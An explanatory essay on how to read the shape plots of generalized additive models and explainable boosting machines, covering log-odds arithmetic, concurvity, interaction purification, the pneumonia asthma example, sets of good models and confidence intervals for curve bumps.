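# How people read the shape plots of generalized additive models

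## What a shape plot shows and what a reader may ask of it

A generalized additive model (GAM) is a statistical model that predicts an outcome by adding up scores, one for each input feature. For instance, a GAM for the risk of dying from pneumonia might turn a patient's age, temperature and breathing rate each into a score, then add the scores. The function that turns a feature's value into its score is called that feature's shape function. Because this function depends on a single number, a shape plot can show it as an ordinary graph, with the feature's value along the bottom and the score up the side.

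The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed GAMs in the 1980s, and researchers now fit them to data on hospital patients, air pollution, ecology and criminal justice. Much of their appeal in machine learning comes from the plots. A reader can see all of a GAM with twenty features in twenty curves and a constant, but has no comparable way to view a neural network with thousands of weights.

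### The formula and one worked prediction

In symbols, a GAM with n features has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here y is the outcome, E[y] is its expected value for a case with the features x₁ to xₙ, b is a constant, and each f is a shape function. The link function g is a fixed formula that connects the sum to the scale of the outcome. When the model predicts a quantity such as a house price, g usually makes no change, and the sum is the prediction. For a yes/no outcome, the model predicts a probability, which has to stay between 0 and 1, but the sum can be any number. The sum is therefore usually expressed in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of "yes". Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of one half, and negative log-odds mean less than that. If every f is a straight line, this yes/no model is ordinary logistic regression.

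Suppose a small model of hospital deaths has the constant −2. For one patient, the age curve stands at +0.8, the curve for breathing rate at +0.5 and the curve for a blood test at −0.2. The sum is

−2 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.9

and turning log-odds back into a probability gives 1/(1 + e^0.9), or about 0.29. A patient with three contributions of zero would have stayed at −2, which is a probability of about 0.12. Nothing else enters the calculation. (The contributions add up in log-odds, so +0.8 is not a fixed number of percentage points.)

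The formula does not fix the height of each curve. Adding 1 to every point of the age curve and subtracting 1 from the constant leaves all predictions unchanged, so a curve's height would mean nothing by itself. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual remedy, which is to subtract each curve's average over the training data, so that the curve averages zero, and then set the constant so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. In the paper's pneumonia data, about one patient in ten died, which corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2. A positive contribution raises the risk above that baseline and a negative one lowers it. The zero line on a shape plot therefore depends on the training records. An age contribution of zero is the average for the patients in those records, and the same curve fitted to an older population would sit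 lower on the plot.

### Smooth curves and staircases

The formula says nothing about what an f looks like. That depends on the training method, and two families of method dominate.

The older one uses splines, smooth curves that consist of simple polynomial pieces joined end to end. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, give the recipe. The computer looks for the curves that minimise the misfit to the data plus a "wiggliness" penalty:

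λ · Σ ∫ [fᵢ″(x)]² dx

The second derivative f″ measures how sharply a curve bends, and λ sets how heavily the fit penalizes bending. A large λ forces the curve towards a straight line, while a small one lets it follow the data closely. Standard software chooses λ automatically. The curve is smooth whether λ is large or small, so a spline turns a sudden jump at a single value into a slope.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) produces steps instead. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presented the first implementation, part of an open-source Microsoft package of the same name. Training first divides each feature's range into bins, and all values in a bin get the same contribution. The current defaults for models of quantities, listed in InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, allow up to 1,024 bins per feature, with roughly equal numbers of records in each.

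The program then sets all the shape functions to zero and begins to boost, which means that it repeatedly fits a very small correction to the remaining error. Each correction is a decision tree that uses only one feature and by default has two leaves, so it amounts to a single cut. For example, if patients over 67 die more often than the current sum predicts, the tree might cut at 67 and assign a positive number to the right of the cut and a negative one to the left. The program shrinks both numbers heavily (the default multiplier is 0.04), adds them to the age function, recomputes the errors and moves on to the next feature. After the last feature it returns to the first, and it can repeat this cycle thousands of times, until the predictions for a held-out part of the data stop improving. Each cut adds a small step to a feature's function, so the finished function is a staircase. To make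 a prediction, the model only has to look up the height of the right step for each feature.

*Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues, 2023) explains that EBM software retrains the entire model several times on random subsamples of the data. InterpretML does this 16 times by default. The plotted curve is the average of those runs, and the error bars show their standard deviation. Averaging makes the staircase finer and smoother, though some of the remaining steps may be noise.

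Since release 0.5.1, in February 2024, the default settings for EBMs have combined round-robin training with "greedy" steps, each of which updates the feature expected to improve the model most. There are ten greedy steps for every round-robin step. Training also now starts with 500 heavily regularized rounds that set the basic shape of each curve. Most descriptions of EBMs cover only the round robin, but according to InterpretML, both changes may alter the graphs. Two analysts who fit an EBM to the same file with default settings, one in 2023 and one today, could therefore get different graphs.

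The choice between splines and trees can change how a shape plot looks. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke fitted both to data on the strength of 1,030 samples of concrete. Their tree-based model, a direct predecessor of the EBM, had a typical error of 4.93, against 5.67 for the splines and 10.43 for a plain linear model. The two sets of curves broadly resemble each other, but their slopes differ in places for the coarse and fine aggregate in the mix. The researchers acknowledged that the smoother plots looked more appealing, but said they missed structure. They added that not everything is smooth, since water boils at a particular temperature, and banks and doctors often use cut-offs to make decisions.

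### The claim of 2012

In the same paper, Lou and colleagues wrote that because GAMs "do not contain any interactions between features", "they can be easily interpreted by users", a claim that has been repeated ever since. The argument is that each feature's contribution depends on that feature alone, so one can plot it alone, and a person who has looked at all the plots has looked at the whole model. To illustrate, they generated 10,000 data points from a known formula, in which one feature entered as a square, another as a logarithm, another as a sine wave and so on, and showed that the fitted plots recovered each shape.

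The paper defined interpretability fairly specifically, as users' ability to understand how much each individual feature contributes, and ranked GAMs one step below linear models on it. It measured accuracy on a dozen datasets. It assumed that people find the plots easy to read, and none of its experiments showed a plot to a reader.

Later statements are bolder. *Explainable Boosting Machine*, InterpretML's own overview, calls EBMs "completely interpretable", and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) repeats the phrase. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) says GAMs are interpretable because the entire model is easy to visualise. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020), which replaces the splines or trees with small neural networks, makes the most careful claim, that its graphs are "an exact description" of how the model computes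 a prediction. This is true of any GAM, but how the model computes a prediction is only one of the things a person may want to know when looking at a curve.

### Four questions about one curve

Take a shape plot on which risk rises with age, dips slightly and rises again. A reader might ask any of the following.

1. The model: what does this model output for a given input?
2. Rival models: would another model, equally accurate on the same data, show the same curve?
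3. The population: how does the outcome really vary with this feature among the people or things that the data describe?
4. Intervention: what would happen to the outcome if somebody changed the feature?

People switch between these readings without noticing, partly because the same everyday sentence can express any of them. "Risk goes up after 85" can describe a model's predictions, elderly patients, or the effect of ageing on the body.

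Only the question about the model has its answer on the page. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the age curve lies flat at −0.27 for adults under about 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. So if two patients differ only in being 70 and 86, the curve adds 0.35 to the older one's log-odds, which multiplies the odds of death by about 1.4. No further data could overturn that reading, because it concerns the model and nothing else. (This particular model also has some pairwise terms, functions of two features usually drawn as heatmaps, which Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, had proposed. A few of them involve age, and a full answer would have to add them in.)

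A single shape plot cannot show whether another model trained on the same data would produce a similar curve. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained several kinds of GAM on the COMPAS data, records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. One was a variant of the EBM that always boosts the most useful feature next and so relies on few features. Another used splines. On an accuracy scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100, the EBM variant scored 74.5 and the spline model 74.3, a gap far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Yet the curve for race was nearly flat in the EBM variant, while the spline model gave race a strong effect. Both plots accurately show their own models, but a reader who saw only the flat one might conclude that race plays no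 part in these data, when the model may have picked up the same signal through other features correlated with race.

Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, report that neural additive models trained on the same data from different random starts often produce different curves, especially where data are sparse.

Agreement between models would not settle the question about the population either. Chang and colleagues also studied the records of some 24,500 intensive-care patients. One feature was the PF ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Both the EBM and a quite different type of GAM showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at a ratio of exactly 332. Doctors usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332, so many of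 the records with that value belong to fairly healthy people. The models are right to predict low risk for these records, but that does not mean lungs work especially well at that ratio.

"How the outcome varies with the feature" also needs a qualification, because a shape function describes what the feature adds after accounting for the other features in the model. Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing features and retraining would change the curves of any remaining features correlated with them. The relation always depends on which features the model includes, so two honest analysts who include different features can get different curves from the same population.

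Using a shape plot to decide how to treat patients can put them in danger. In the pneumonia data, patients with a history of asthma died less often than other patients, so the model gave asthma a negative contribution. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their risk fell below that of the general population. The model was therefore correct that asthma went with lower risk in this population, under the care it was then getting. But asthma does not protect anybody from pneumonia, and the purpose of the project was to decide which patients could safely stay out of hospital. A doctor who sent asthmatics home because of their low scores would have denied them the treatment that had lowered their risk.

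In the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says that the same pneumonia model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. The insurer wants to know who will die under present care, which the curves can show, but a doctor would use the model to change that care.

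## Why an exact plot does not guarantee a correct understanding

The case for calling GAMs fully understandable rests on a short argument:

1. The shape plots, together with the constant and the link function, fix every prediction the model makes.
2. A person can read each plot.
3. So a person who has the plots understands the model.

In *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023), Siems, Ripken and colleagues write that shape functions allow practitioners "to fully understand the learned prediction rule", but most of their paper is about one way this can fail. Caruana and colleagues wrote that their model's predictions can be fully "understood", with the quotation marks in the original.

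The plots of a purely additive model determine every prediction it makes. But even if people can read each curve correctly, which is a question for experiments, they may not understand the model as a whole. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, and a child can learn every rule, but nobody knows the answer. Knowing every curve in a GAM can still leave a lot to work out about the model, and some of it is surprisingly hard.

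### One height, many probabilities

Take a contribution of +0.5 in a model for a yes/no outcome. It multiplies everybody's odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. A person who would otherwise have a probability of 0.20 moves to 0.29, while a person at 0.018 moves to 0.029. The first gains nine percentage points and the other gains one. For small contributions, the change in probability is roughly

contribution × p(1 − p)

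where p is the probability before the change. The product p(1 − p) is largest at one half and shrinks towards zero at both ends. So the curve gives the change in log-odds exactly, but to get the change in probability, a reader also has to know what all the other curves add up to for that person.

Experts also make mistakes when converting log-odds to odds. Caruana and colleagues discussed a patient whose six largest contributions total more than +1.5 and wrote that these terms "triple the odds". A total of +1.5 multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

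Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) tested skilled people on this in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*. In their motivating example, Alice and Bob have risks of 0.10 and 0.25, and the model classes anyone at 0.5 or above as high-risk. Both ask what will happen if they raise a certain feature by one unit, and both receive the same coefficient, 1.61, which multiplies the odds by five. Alice's risk rises to about 0.36, so she stays low-risk, while Bob's rises to 0.625, which makes him high-risk.

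For the survey, the researchers wrote to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JP Morgan, and analysed the answers of the 36 who completed the practice examples and enough of the questions. Each respondent saw two small models side by side, each with a constant and two coefficients, along with an input and both models' outputs. One feature then changed, and respondents had to say whether each output would rise or fall and by roughly how much (0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know"). One model was always a logistic regression and the other a linearised version of it, but the researchers did not tell respondents this.

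The signs of the coefficients show the direction of the change, so the linearised model had only a small advantage on direction (95% confidence interval 3 to 16 percentage points). Its advantage on the size of the change was larger (23 to 50 points). For the logistic model, "don't know" was the most common answer, followed by wrong answers and then correct ones. Respondents barely noticed the difference between the models. Most said neither was easier to use, while 13 chose the linearised model and one chose the logistic model.

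The linearised model replaces the S-shaped link with three straight pieces. If z is the sum of the constant and the contributions, the probability is

½ + z/5.2, cut off at 0 and 1

so a contribution of +0.5 adds about 0.096 for everybody between the cut-offs. It needs no retraining, and on a set of credit and bankruptcy datasets it hardly changed how well the models ranked cases. But it rounds risks below about 7% to zero and risks above about 93% to certainty. On loan data from Lending Club, some of the linearised models turned about 80% of predictions into certainties. The person who moved from 0.018 to 0.029 would have a risk of exactly zero both times. That would be a poor tool for the pneumonia data, where only about one patient in ten died and the doctors wanted to pick out the safest patients.

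Dervovic and colleagues conclude that sharing shape functions also misleads people, but this goes beyond what their survey showed. All its models had straight-line effects, and respondents read numbers, not plots. They also had to guess what kind of model they were looking at, which a GAM's user normally knows. Someone who knew the kind of model and had a calculator could have answered every question correctly. The result is about people reading log-odds without help, so it does not apply to a GAM for house prices, whose contributions are already in dollars.

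### Two curves that share one signal

Suppose two models predict risk from a patient's blood pressure in each arm, and the two readings nearly always agree to within a few units. Model A adds 0.01 for every unit above 120 in the left arm and ignores the right arm. Model B adds 0.03 for every unit above 120 in the left arm and subtracts 0.02 for every unit above 120 in the right. For a patient with 140 on the left and 142 on the right, model A gives 0.20 and model B gives 0.60 − 0.44 = 0.16. The predictions hardly differ, so the data provide little basis for choosing between the models. But A's plots show no effect of pressure in the right arm, while B's show risk falling as that pressure rises.

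Both sets of plots are exact. Model B gives a lower score when the right-arm reading rises and the left-arm reading stays the same, but almost no patient has readings like that. A reader who sees only B's right-arm curve will conclude that B rates people with high blood pressure as safer, when it gives them higher scores. This is a mistake about how the model behaves, regardless of how well the model describes the world.

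Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It arises when there are functions h₁ to hₙ, not all zero, such that

h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₙ(xₙ) ≈ 0

for the cases in the data. One can then add any moderate multiple of each h to the matching shape function, and the predictions barely move. Sometimes the sum is exactly zero. Body-mass index is weight divided by height squared, so log(BMI) − log(weight) + 2·log(height) = 0 for every patient, and a GAM with all three features has infinitely many sets of curves that predict exactly the same. Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction*, mention these three features as a typical case in medical records. They pruned correlated features from the records of some 363,000 patients before fitting their EBM.

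Checking the features for linear correlation will not always reveal the problem. Siems and colleagues constructed two features with no linear correlation, a random number z and its absolute value |z|. A neural additive model trained on them still learned contributions with a correlation of 0.92.

The same researchers trained neural additive models on California house prices from 60 different random starts. The contributions of a district's population and its number of households largely cancelled each other out. When the researchers added a penalty for correlation between contributions, both curves shrank to nearly nothing, and the typical error on new data rose by about 10%. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other features, looked virtually the same throughout. So concurvity makes some of a model's plots unreliable but not others, and a reader who sees only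 the plots cannot tell which.

In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) doubt that such a penalty solves the problem. If two features are identical, the penalised model keeps one of them arbitrarily. They also trained models on artificial data in which the outcome depends directly on three features, one of which is almost fully determined by a fourth. The typical error was 0.528 with the three true features and 0.539 when the fourth was swapped in, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. A reader of the second model would see a tidy curve for a feature with no direct effect on the outcome. Zhang and colleagues say one stable model might be enough for automating a decision, but to learn about the data they would give experts several good models to compare.

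### When a curve and a heatmap trade places

Many GAMs also have pairwise terms, which further weaken the link between a feature and its curve. For example, a model might add 1 to a patient's score if the patient has both of two particular conditions, and add nothing otherwise. Here are two ways to write this model.

| Patient has | Heatmap only | Constant + first curve + second curve + heatmap |
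|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0 |
| Only the first | 0 | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| Only the second | 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 |

Models with identical outputs can have contradictory plots. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show this in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, using the example of a score that rises by one point only when a person has both of two conditions. If the heatmap contains the whole effect, both curves are flat and neither condition seems to matter alone. The curves can instead add half a point for each condition, with the heatmap correcting the total. They can also add a full point for each condition, with the heatmap subtracting one point from anybody who has at least one of them.

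Their remedy, called purification, is a rule that picks out one version. Anything a single-feature curve can express has to go into that curve, and the heatmap keeps only the remainder. The computer takes the average of each row of the heatmap, subtracts it from the row and adds it to the curve of the row's feature. It then does the same with the columns. Changing the columns can disturb the rows again, so the computer repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. Finally, it moves the average of each curve into the constant. Every number subtracted in one place is added in another, so no prediction changes. If all four kinds of patient are equally common, purification turns the heatmap-only version above into the version on the right.

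However, the averages depend on the population they are taken over. Suppose instead that each condition affects one patient in ten, independently of the other. The first condition now adds a point for only a tenth of the patients who have it, so its purified curve rises by 0.1 instead of 0.5. The model is the same and still gives each patient the same score. Lengerich and colleagues recommend weighting by the true distribution of the data, but admit that one can only estimate it. On the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, the strength of the purified effects varied considerably with the weighting.

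How much purification matters depends on how the model was trained. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices that had not been built to favour single-feature terms, the raw heatmap of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification moved the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco to the right places. GA2M training usually fits the curves before the heatmaps, which prevents most of this problem. Purifying such a model of deaths in intensive care hardly changed the age curve, but it noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that appeared in many pairwise terms. Van Ness and colleagues describe purification as a part of EBM training. Lengerich and colleagues designed the procedure to also handle terms with more than two features, starting with the terms that have the most features and working down. *Inherently Interpretable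 Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) follows the same order.

Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. Lengerich and colleagues point out that y = x₁ · x₂ looks like a textbook interaction, but taking logs gives log y = log x₁ + log x₂, which has none. Similarly, a GAM for a yes/no outcome contains no interactions in log-odds, but in probabilities the effect of one feature depends on all the others, as in the example of Alice and Bob.

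### From one curve to thirty

Even if every curve is unique and the reader is at home with log-odds, the curves still have to be put together. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and the paper shows 28 of them. A second model in the paper, which predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days, has 4,456. Caruana and colleagues did not try to go through them all and instead showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients. One of these patients had a predicted probability of 0.93. The six contributions add up to about 1.49, which, starting from the average readmission rate of 8.9%, gets the patient to a probability of only about 0.30. The rest of the way comes from terms that are not on the page. (The paper acknowledges that six terms cannot tell the full story, and says that often fewer than 100 matter for any one patient.)

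Small reading errors also add up. If a person reads one height off each of thirty plots and misjudges each by 0.05 in a random direction, the total will typically be off by about 0.27. If the errors all go the same way, it will be off by 1.5.

Software can do the adding needed to predict one case, but people also ask other questions about a model, and some of those are difficult for software too. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) worked out how the computing time for several such questions grows with the size of the GAM. In the table below, "fast" means that a method exists whose computing time grows only moderately. "Hard" means that no such method can exist for all cases if P ≠ NP, a standard and widely believed assumption in computer science. Except for the Shapley values for a predicted quantity, the questions are about a GAM that outputs yes or no depending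 on whether the sum reaches a threshold.

| Question | Each feature has a few listed values | Continuous features, spline curves | Continuous features, curves from neural networks or boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which smallest set of features guarantees this decision, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Which smallest set of features could reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Does this feature ever change a decision? | Hard | Fast | Hard |
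| If some features stay fixed, how often does the decision stay the same? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Shapley values for a predicted quantity | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Shapley values for a yes/no decision | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Shapley values are a popular way to divide a prediction among the features. Each feature's value is the average of what it adds to the prediction over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.

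The fast results come from a simple procedure. To find the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision, a program looks up the highest and lowest point of each curve, ranks the features by how far a change in each could push the total towards the other side, and holds them fixed in that order until no change in the others could reverse the decision. A patient reader could do the same with the plots. The task becomes hard if a curve exists only as a neural network, because its highest and lowest points can be hard to find. An EBM avoids this difficulty by dividing features into bins, which Bassan and colleagues recommend.

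Bins do not help a reader tell whether a feature ever changes a decision. Suppose a feature contributes either 0 or 0.1. It matters only if the other contributions can bring the sum to just below the threshold, within 0.1 of it. With 29 other yes/no features there are over 500 million combinations, too many for a reader to check, though a computer could do it in seconds. Each further feature doubles the number, so with a hundred features a computer could not try them all either. Shortcuts exist for many models, but none works quickly for all of them. Each plot has only two points, so anyone could read it at a glance, and together the plots determine the answer completely, but a reader could not find that answer by looking at them.

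These are worst-case results for GAMs without pairwise terms, and they describe how hard the tasks are for computers, not for readers. A hospital's actual model may well be easier to analyze. Bassan and colleagues also show that, for features with a few listed values, rounding the coefficients to limited precision makes two of the hard tasks manageable: counting how often a decision stays the same and computing its Shapley values.

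### The asthma curve and who noticed it

None of this concerns what happens to actual patients. The standard example there is the asthma curve in the pneumonia data, which described the records accurately but was dangerous as a guide to treatment. Defenders of GAMs use the same example to argue for these models, and the history gives them a good deal of support.

In the mid-1990s, a project compared several kinds of model for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86 (guessing scores 0.5), against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system, which learned readable rules, produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the researchers assumed that the networks had picked up the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not find out what else the networks had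 learned. For example, the networks might also have rated pregnant women as low risk if those women, like the asthma patients, had received especially good care. The project therefore used logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a coefficient that anyone could see and change.

Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, concludes that readable rules were the key to the discovery. His later work supports this. When he and his colleagues trained their GA2M on 9,847 pneumonia patients, the plots showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. The odd curve for heart rate, which a neural network trained on the same records would not have revealed, led them to notice that no patients had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because normal rates had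 been entered as zero.

As a reason to prefer a GAM to a black box, I think this is hard to beat.

The pneumonia example is weaker evidence that whoever has the plots understands the model. The minus sign next to asthma looked wrong only to people who already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and the explanation, prompt intensive care, came from their knowledge of hospitals. For lung disease and chest pain, Caruana and colleagues only suspect a similar cause and call for further investigation. An error that matched expectations would go unnoticed. If good care had halved the extra risk of some group, its curve would still be positive and would look right to a doctor, but the model would understate the danger of sending those patients home.

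Caruana and colleagues warn about this themselves: because the models are intelligible, they write, "it is tempting to interpret them causally".

Repairing the model also takes outside knowledge. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But the records cannot show how high the new curve should be, because asthmatics usually got intensive care, and Caruana notes in his slides that collecting the right data would be unethical. The height therefore has to come from medical judgement. Deleting the term may not be enough either. The data also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and if these often occur with asthma, their curves may already include part of the benefit of the treatment. That part would stay in the model after the asthma term was deleted.

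## When small bumps and jumps mean something

The asthma term was a single number with a surprising sign, so a doctor could notice it without studying a curve. Many oddities in shape plots are subtler. For example, risk rises with blood pressure but dips near 175, or it jumps between the ages of 79 and 80. The reader has to decide whether such a dip or jump is worth thinking about.

The plot shows exactly what the model computes, so the uncertainty is about what caused a small bump or jump. It may be sampling noise, which would vanish in a new set of patients, or a product of the training algorithm. It may reflect how the data were recorded, like the drop in the PF ratio plot at the value used to fill in missing measurements. Or the outcome may really change at that point in this population, though perhaps because of what hospitals do at that value rather than anything in the body.

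### Twenty deaths or twenty-six

Suppose two neighbouring bins of a feature hold 200 patients each, and the true risk of death is 10% in both. If n patients in a bin die at a rate p, the log-odds calculated from them have a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about

1/√(n · p(1 − p))

For 200 patients at 10% risk, the standard error is 1/√18, or 0.24. The errors in the two bins are independent, so their variances add, and the difference between the bins has a standard error of √(1/18 + 1/18), or about 0.33. A jump of 0.3 is smaller than that. It corresponds to 20 deaths in one bin and 26 in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

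With 20,000 patients in each bin, the standard error falls to a tenth of its former size, about 0.033. The same jump of 0.3 now corresponds to 2,000 deaths in one bin and roughly 2,600 in the other. That is a difference of nine standard errors, which is too large to plausibly attribute to chance.

Readers also pick out the largest jumps, some of which can arise by chance. If a feature had 200 bins of 200 patients each, and the risk were 10% in every bin, about ten of the 199 pairs of neighbouring bins would still differ by more than 0.65 in log-odds, or nearly two standard errors. A reader would notice those ten. Real bins can hold far fewer patients. The intensive-care records in which the PF ratio caused trouble cover about 24,500 patients, of whom about one in eight died. Dividing them into 1,024 equal bins would leave about 24 patients and three deaths in each, and the standard error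 of a difference between neighbours would be about 0.9.

This arithmetic applies to raw bin estimates, before any smoothing or bagging (averaging over retrained models). An EBM never estimates a bin on its own, since each cut compares everybody on the left with everybody on the right, and bagging flattens steps that appear in only a few of the runs. Most chance jumps will have shrunk in the finished curve, so a jump of 0.3 there is better evidence of a real jump than a difference of 0.3 between two raw death rates, though we can't calculate how much better from the formula. Real jumps shrink too, so the curve may understate them.

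### The same records, different curves

Even with plenty of patients in every bin, a bump or jump may not be real, because the training method also shapes the curve. Chang and colleagues, whose GAMs disagreed about race in the COMPAS records, compared nine ways of training a GAM on ten datasets with yes/no outcomes. The datasets came from medicine, criminal justice, finance and retail, and ranged from 457 to 284,807 records. Four of the methods did about equally well, averaging between 86.4 and 86.6 on the paper's 50-to-100 accuracy scale. Two were the EBM and a similar model made with the boosting software XGBoost, restricted to one cut per tree. The other two were splines and the fused lasso (FLAM), which gives each value of a feature its own height but penalizes differences between neighbouring heights, so its curves have long flat stretches.

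These methods were about equally accurate, but their curves differed. In the COMPAS data, FLAM produced a flat curve for a defendant's length of stay in jail, while the splines produced one that rose steeply.

Some of the disagreement comes from how many features a model uses. The researchers measured this by starting with the constant alone, adding the curves back one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduced the error most, and recording how quickly the error fell. A model that relies on only a few curves scores near 0, and one that spreads its predictions evenly over all of them scores near 50. EBMs averaged 20.4, against 16.2 for the variant that always boosts the most useful feature. When predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year from census data, the variant's loss (a measure of prediction error) was 5% higher than the EBM's overall but 19% higher for the 271 people whose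 race the census listed as "Other". The group is small, but the result illustrates how flattening a curve can reduce a model's accuracy only a little on average but more for a few people.

To find out which curves were right, Chang and colleagues needed data with a known answer. They kept the real features but replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones, drawn at random from a GAM they had already trained. They could then treat that GAM's curves as the truth and measure how far each method's curves differed from them. They repeated this with five different GAMs. Methods tended to do best when the truth came from a model of their own kind. Splines recovered smooth curves well and jumpy ones badly, and the reverse was true for FLAM.

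The researchers therefore scored each method by its worst result across the five sources, on a scale from 0 (the worst method) to 100 (the best). FLAM averaged 53.8, the XGBoost model 52.2, EBMs 38.1 and splines 35.1. The paper recommends tree-based GAMs and ranks EBMs first overall, but EBMs tie with splines on both of its direct measures of fidelity to the data. EBMs lead overall because of the other criteria, one of which is the ability to detect anomalies like the drop in the PF ratio.

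Another of these anomalies appears in the intensive-care data, where the EBM's curve for blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that doctors use these values as treatment thresholds, so patients just above one get more aggressive care and die less often than patients just below it. Neither the splines nor FLAM showed the dips.

The same paper gives reason to doubt this. When a spline model generated the artificial outcomes, the true curve for blood pressure was smooth and had no treatment thresholds, but the tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and an abrupt jump at 225. Chang and colleagues present this as an example of the method's own bias distorting the true curve. So the method can produce a step without a treatment effect at two of the three places where they had suspected one. Doctors do use treatment thresholds, and the dips in the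 real data may be larger than the artificial ones, but the plot alone is poor evidence that thresholds caused the dips.

### Whether the predictions need the jump

Instead of comparing a handful of methods, one can try to describe all the good models of a single kind. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, do this for GAMs whose curves are staircases with few steps. Their training minimises

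misfit + λ₂ · (size of the contributions) + λₛ · (number of steps)

and they count a model as good if this total is at most θ, a limit the analyst chooses. Researchers call the collection of all such models a Rashomon set.

Once the positions of the cuts are fixed, a model is just a list of step heights, so one can think of it as a point in a space with one dimension per step. The good models form a convex region in that space, which means that any average of two good models is also good. Zhong and colleagues approximate the region with the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it:

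(ω − ω₀)ᵀ Q (ω − ω₀) ≤ 1

Here ω is the list of heights, ω₀ is the centre of the ellipsoid, and the matrix Q determines how far the ellipsoid extends in each direction. If the ellipsoid is narrow in some direction, the data constrain that combination of heights tightly. Removing a jump means requiring two neighbouring heights to be equal, which cuts a flat slice through the ellipsoid. The slice is also an ellipsoid, and a short formula gives its shape.

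A program can quickly draw many good models from the ellipsoid, and the analyst can see whether a jump appears in all of them or only in some. The program can also look for a good model whose curve never falls, choosing the one nearest the centre. If one exists, the dip isn't needed for good predictions. Zhong and colleagues want people to use the set of good models to find out whether sudden changes in a curve are true patterns or random fluctuations.

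The two bins from earlier show a difficulty with that last use. With 20 deaths in one bin and 26 in the other, the misfit (logistic loss) is 142.3 if each bin has its own height and 142.7 if they share one, a difference of about 0.3%. If θ allows models up to 1% worse than the best, the set includes models without the jump. With 100 times as many patients and deaths, both losses are 100 times larger, so the difference is still about 0.3%. The jump is now beyond reasonable doubt, but the set still includes models without it.

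A set defined this way shows whether accurate prediction depends on a jump, but not whether the jump is noise. To test for noise, the analyst would have to tighten θ as the data grow.

### Error bars and confidence intervals

The error bars that come with an EBM can mislead readers about whether a bump is real. They show how much the curve varies between the runs of bagging, but the runs share many of their records and all smooth the data in the same way. If this smoothing puts every run too high at some point, the curves will be close together and the error bar will be short.

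Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, set out to replace these bars with confidence intervals that have a theory behind them. Ordinary boosting is hard to analyze because each tree depends on all the trees before it. Their main change is to average the trees instead of adding them up. In round b, with a learning rate λ, the update is

new curve = ((b − 1)/b) · old curve + (λ/b) · new tree

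As the rounds go on, the curve settles down, and its height at any point x becomes a weighted sum of the outcomes in the training data, r₁y₁ + r₂y₂ + … + rₙyₙ. The weights depend on how often the trees put x in the same leaf as each of the training records. If each outcome has a chance error with standard deviation σ, the height has a standard error of

σ · √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)

and the 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side. (Averaging shrinks the curve in some versions of the algorithm, so the curve and its interval then have to be scaled back up.)

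Each 95% interval is for one point on one curve. If the assumptions hold and one repeated the study many times, the interval at age 80 would contain the age curve's true height there in about 95% of the studies. In a plot with 200 such intervals, one should expect about ten to miss the true height.

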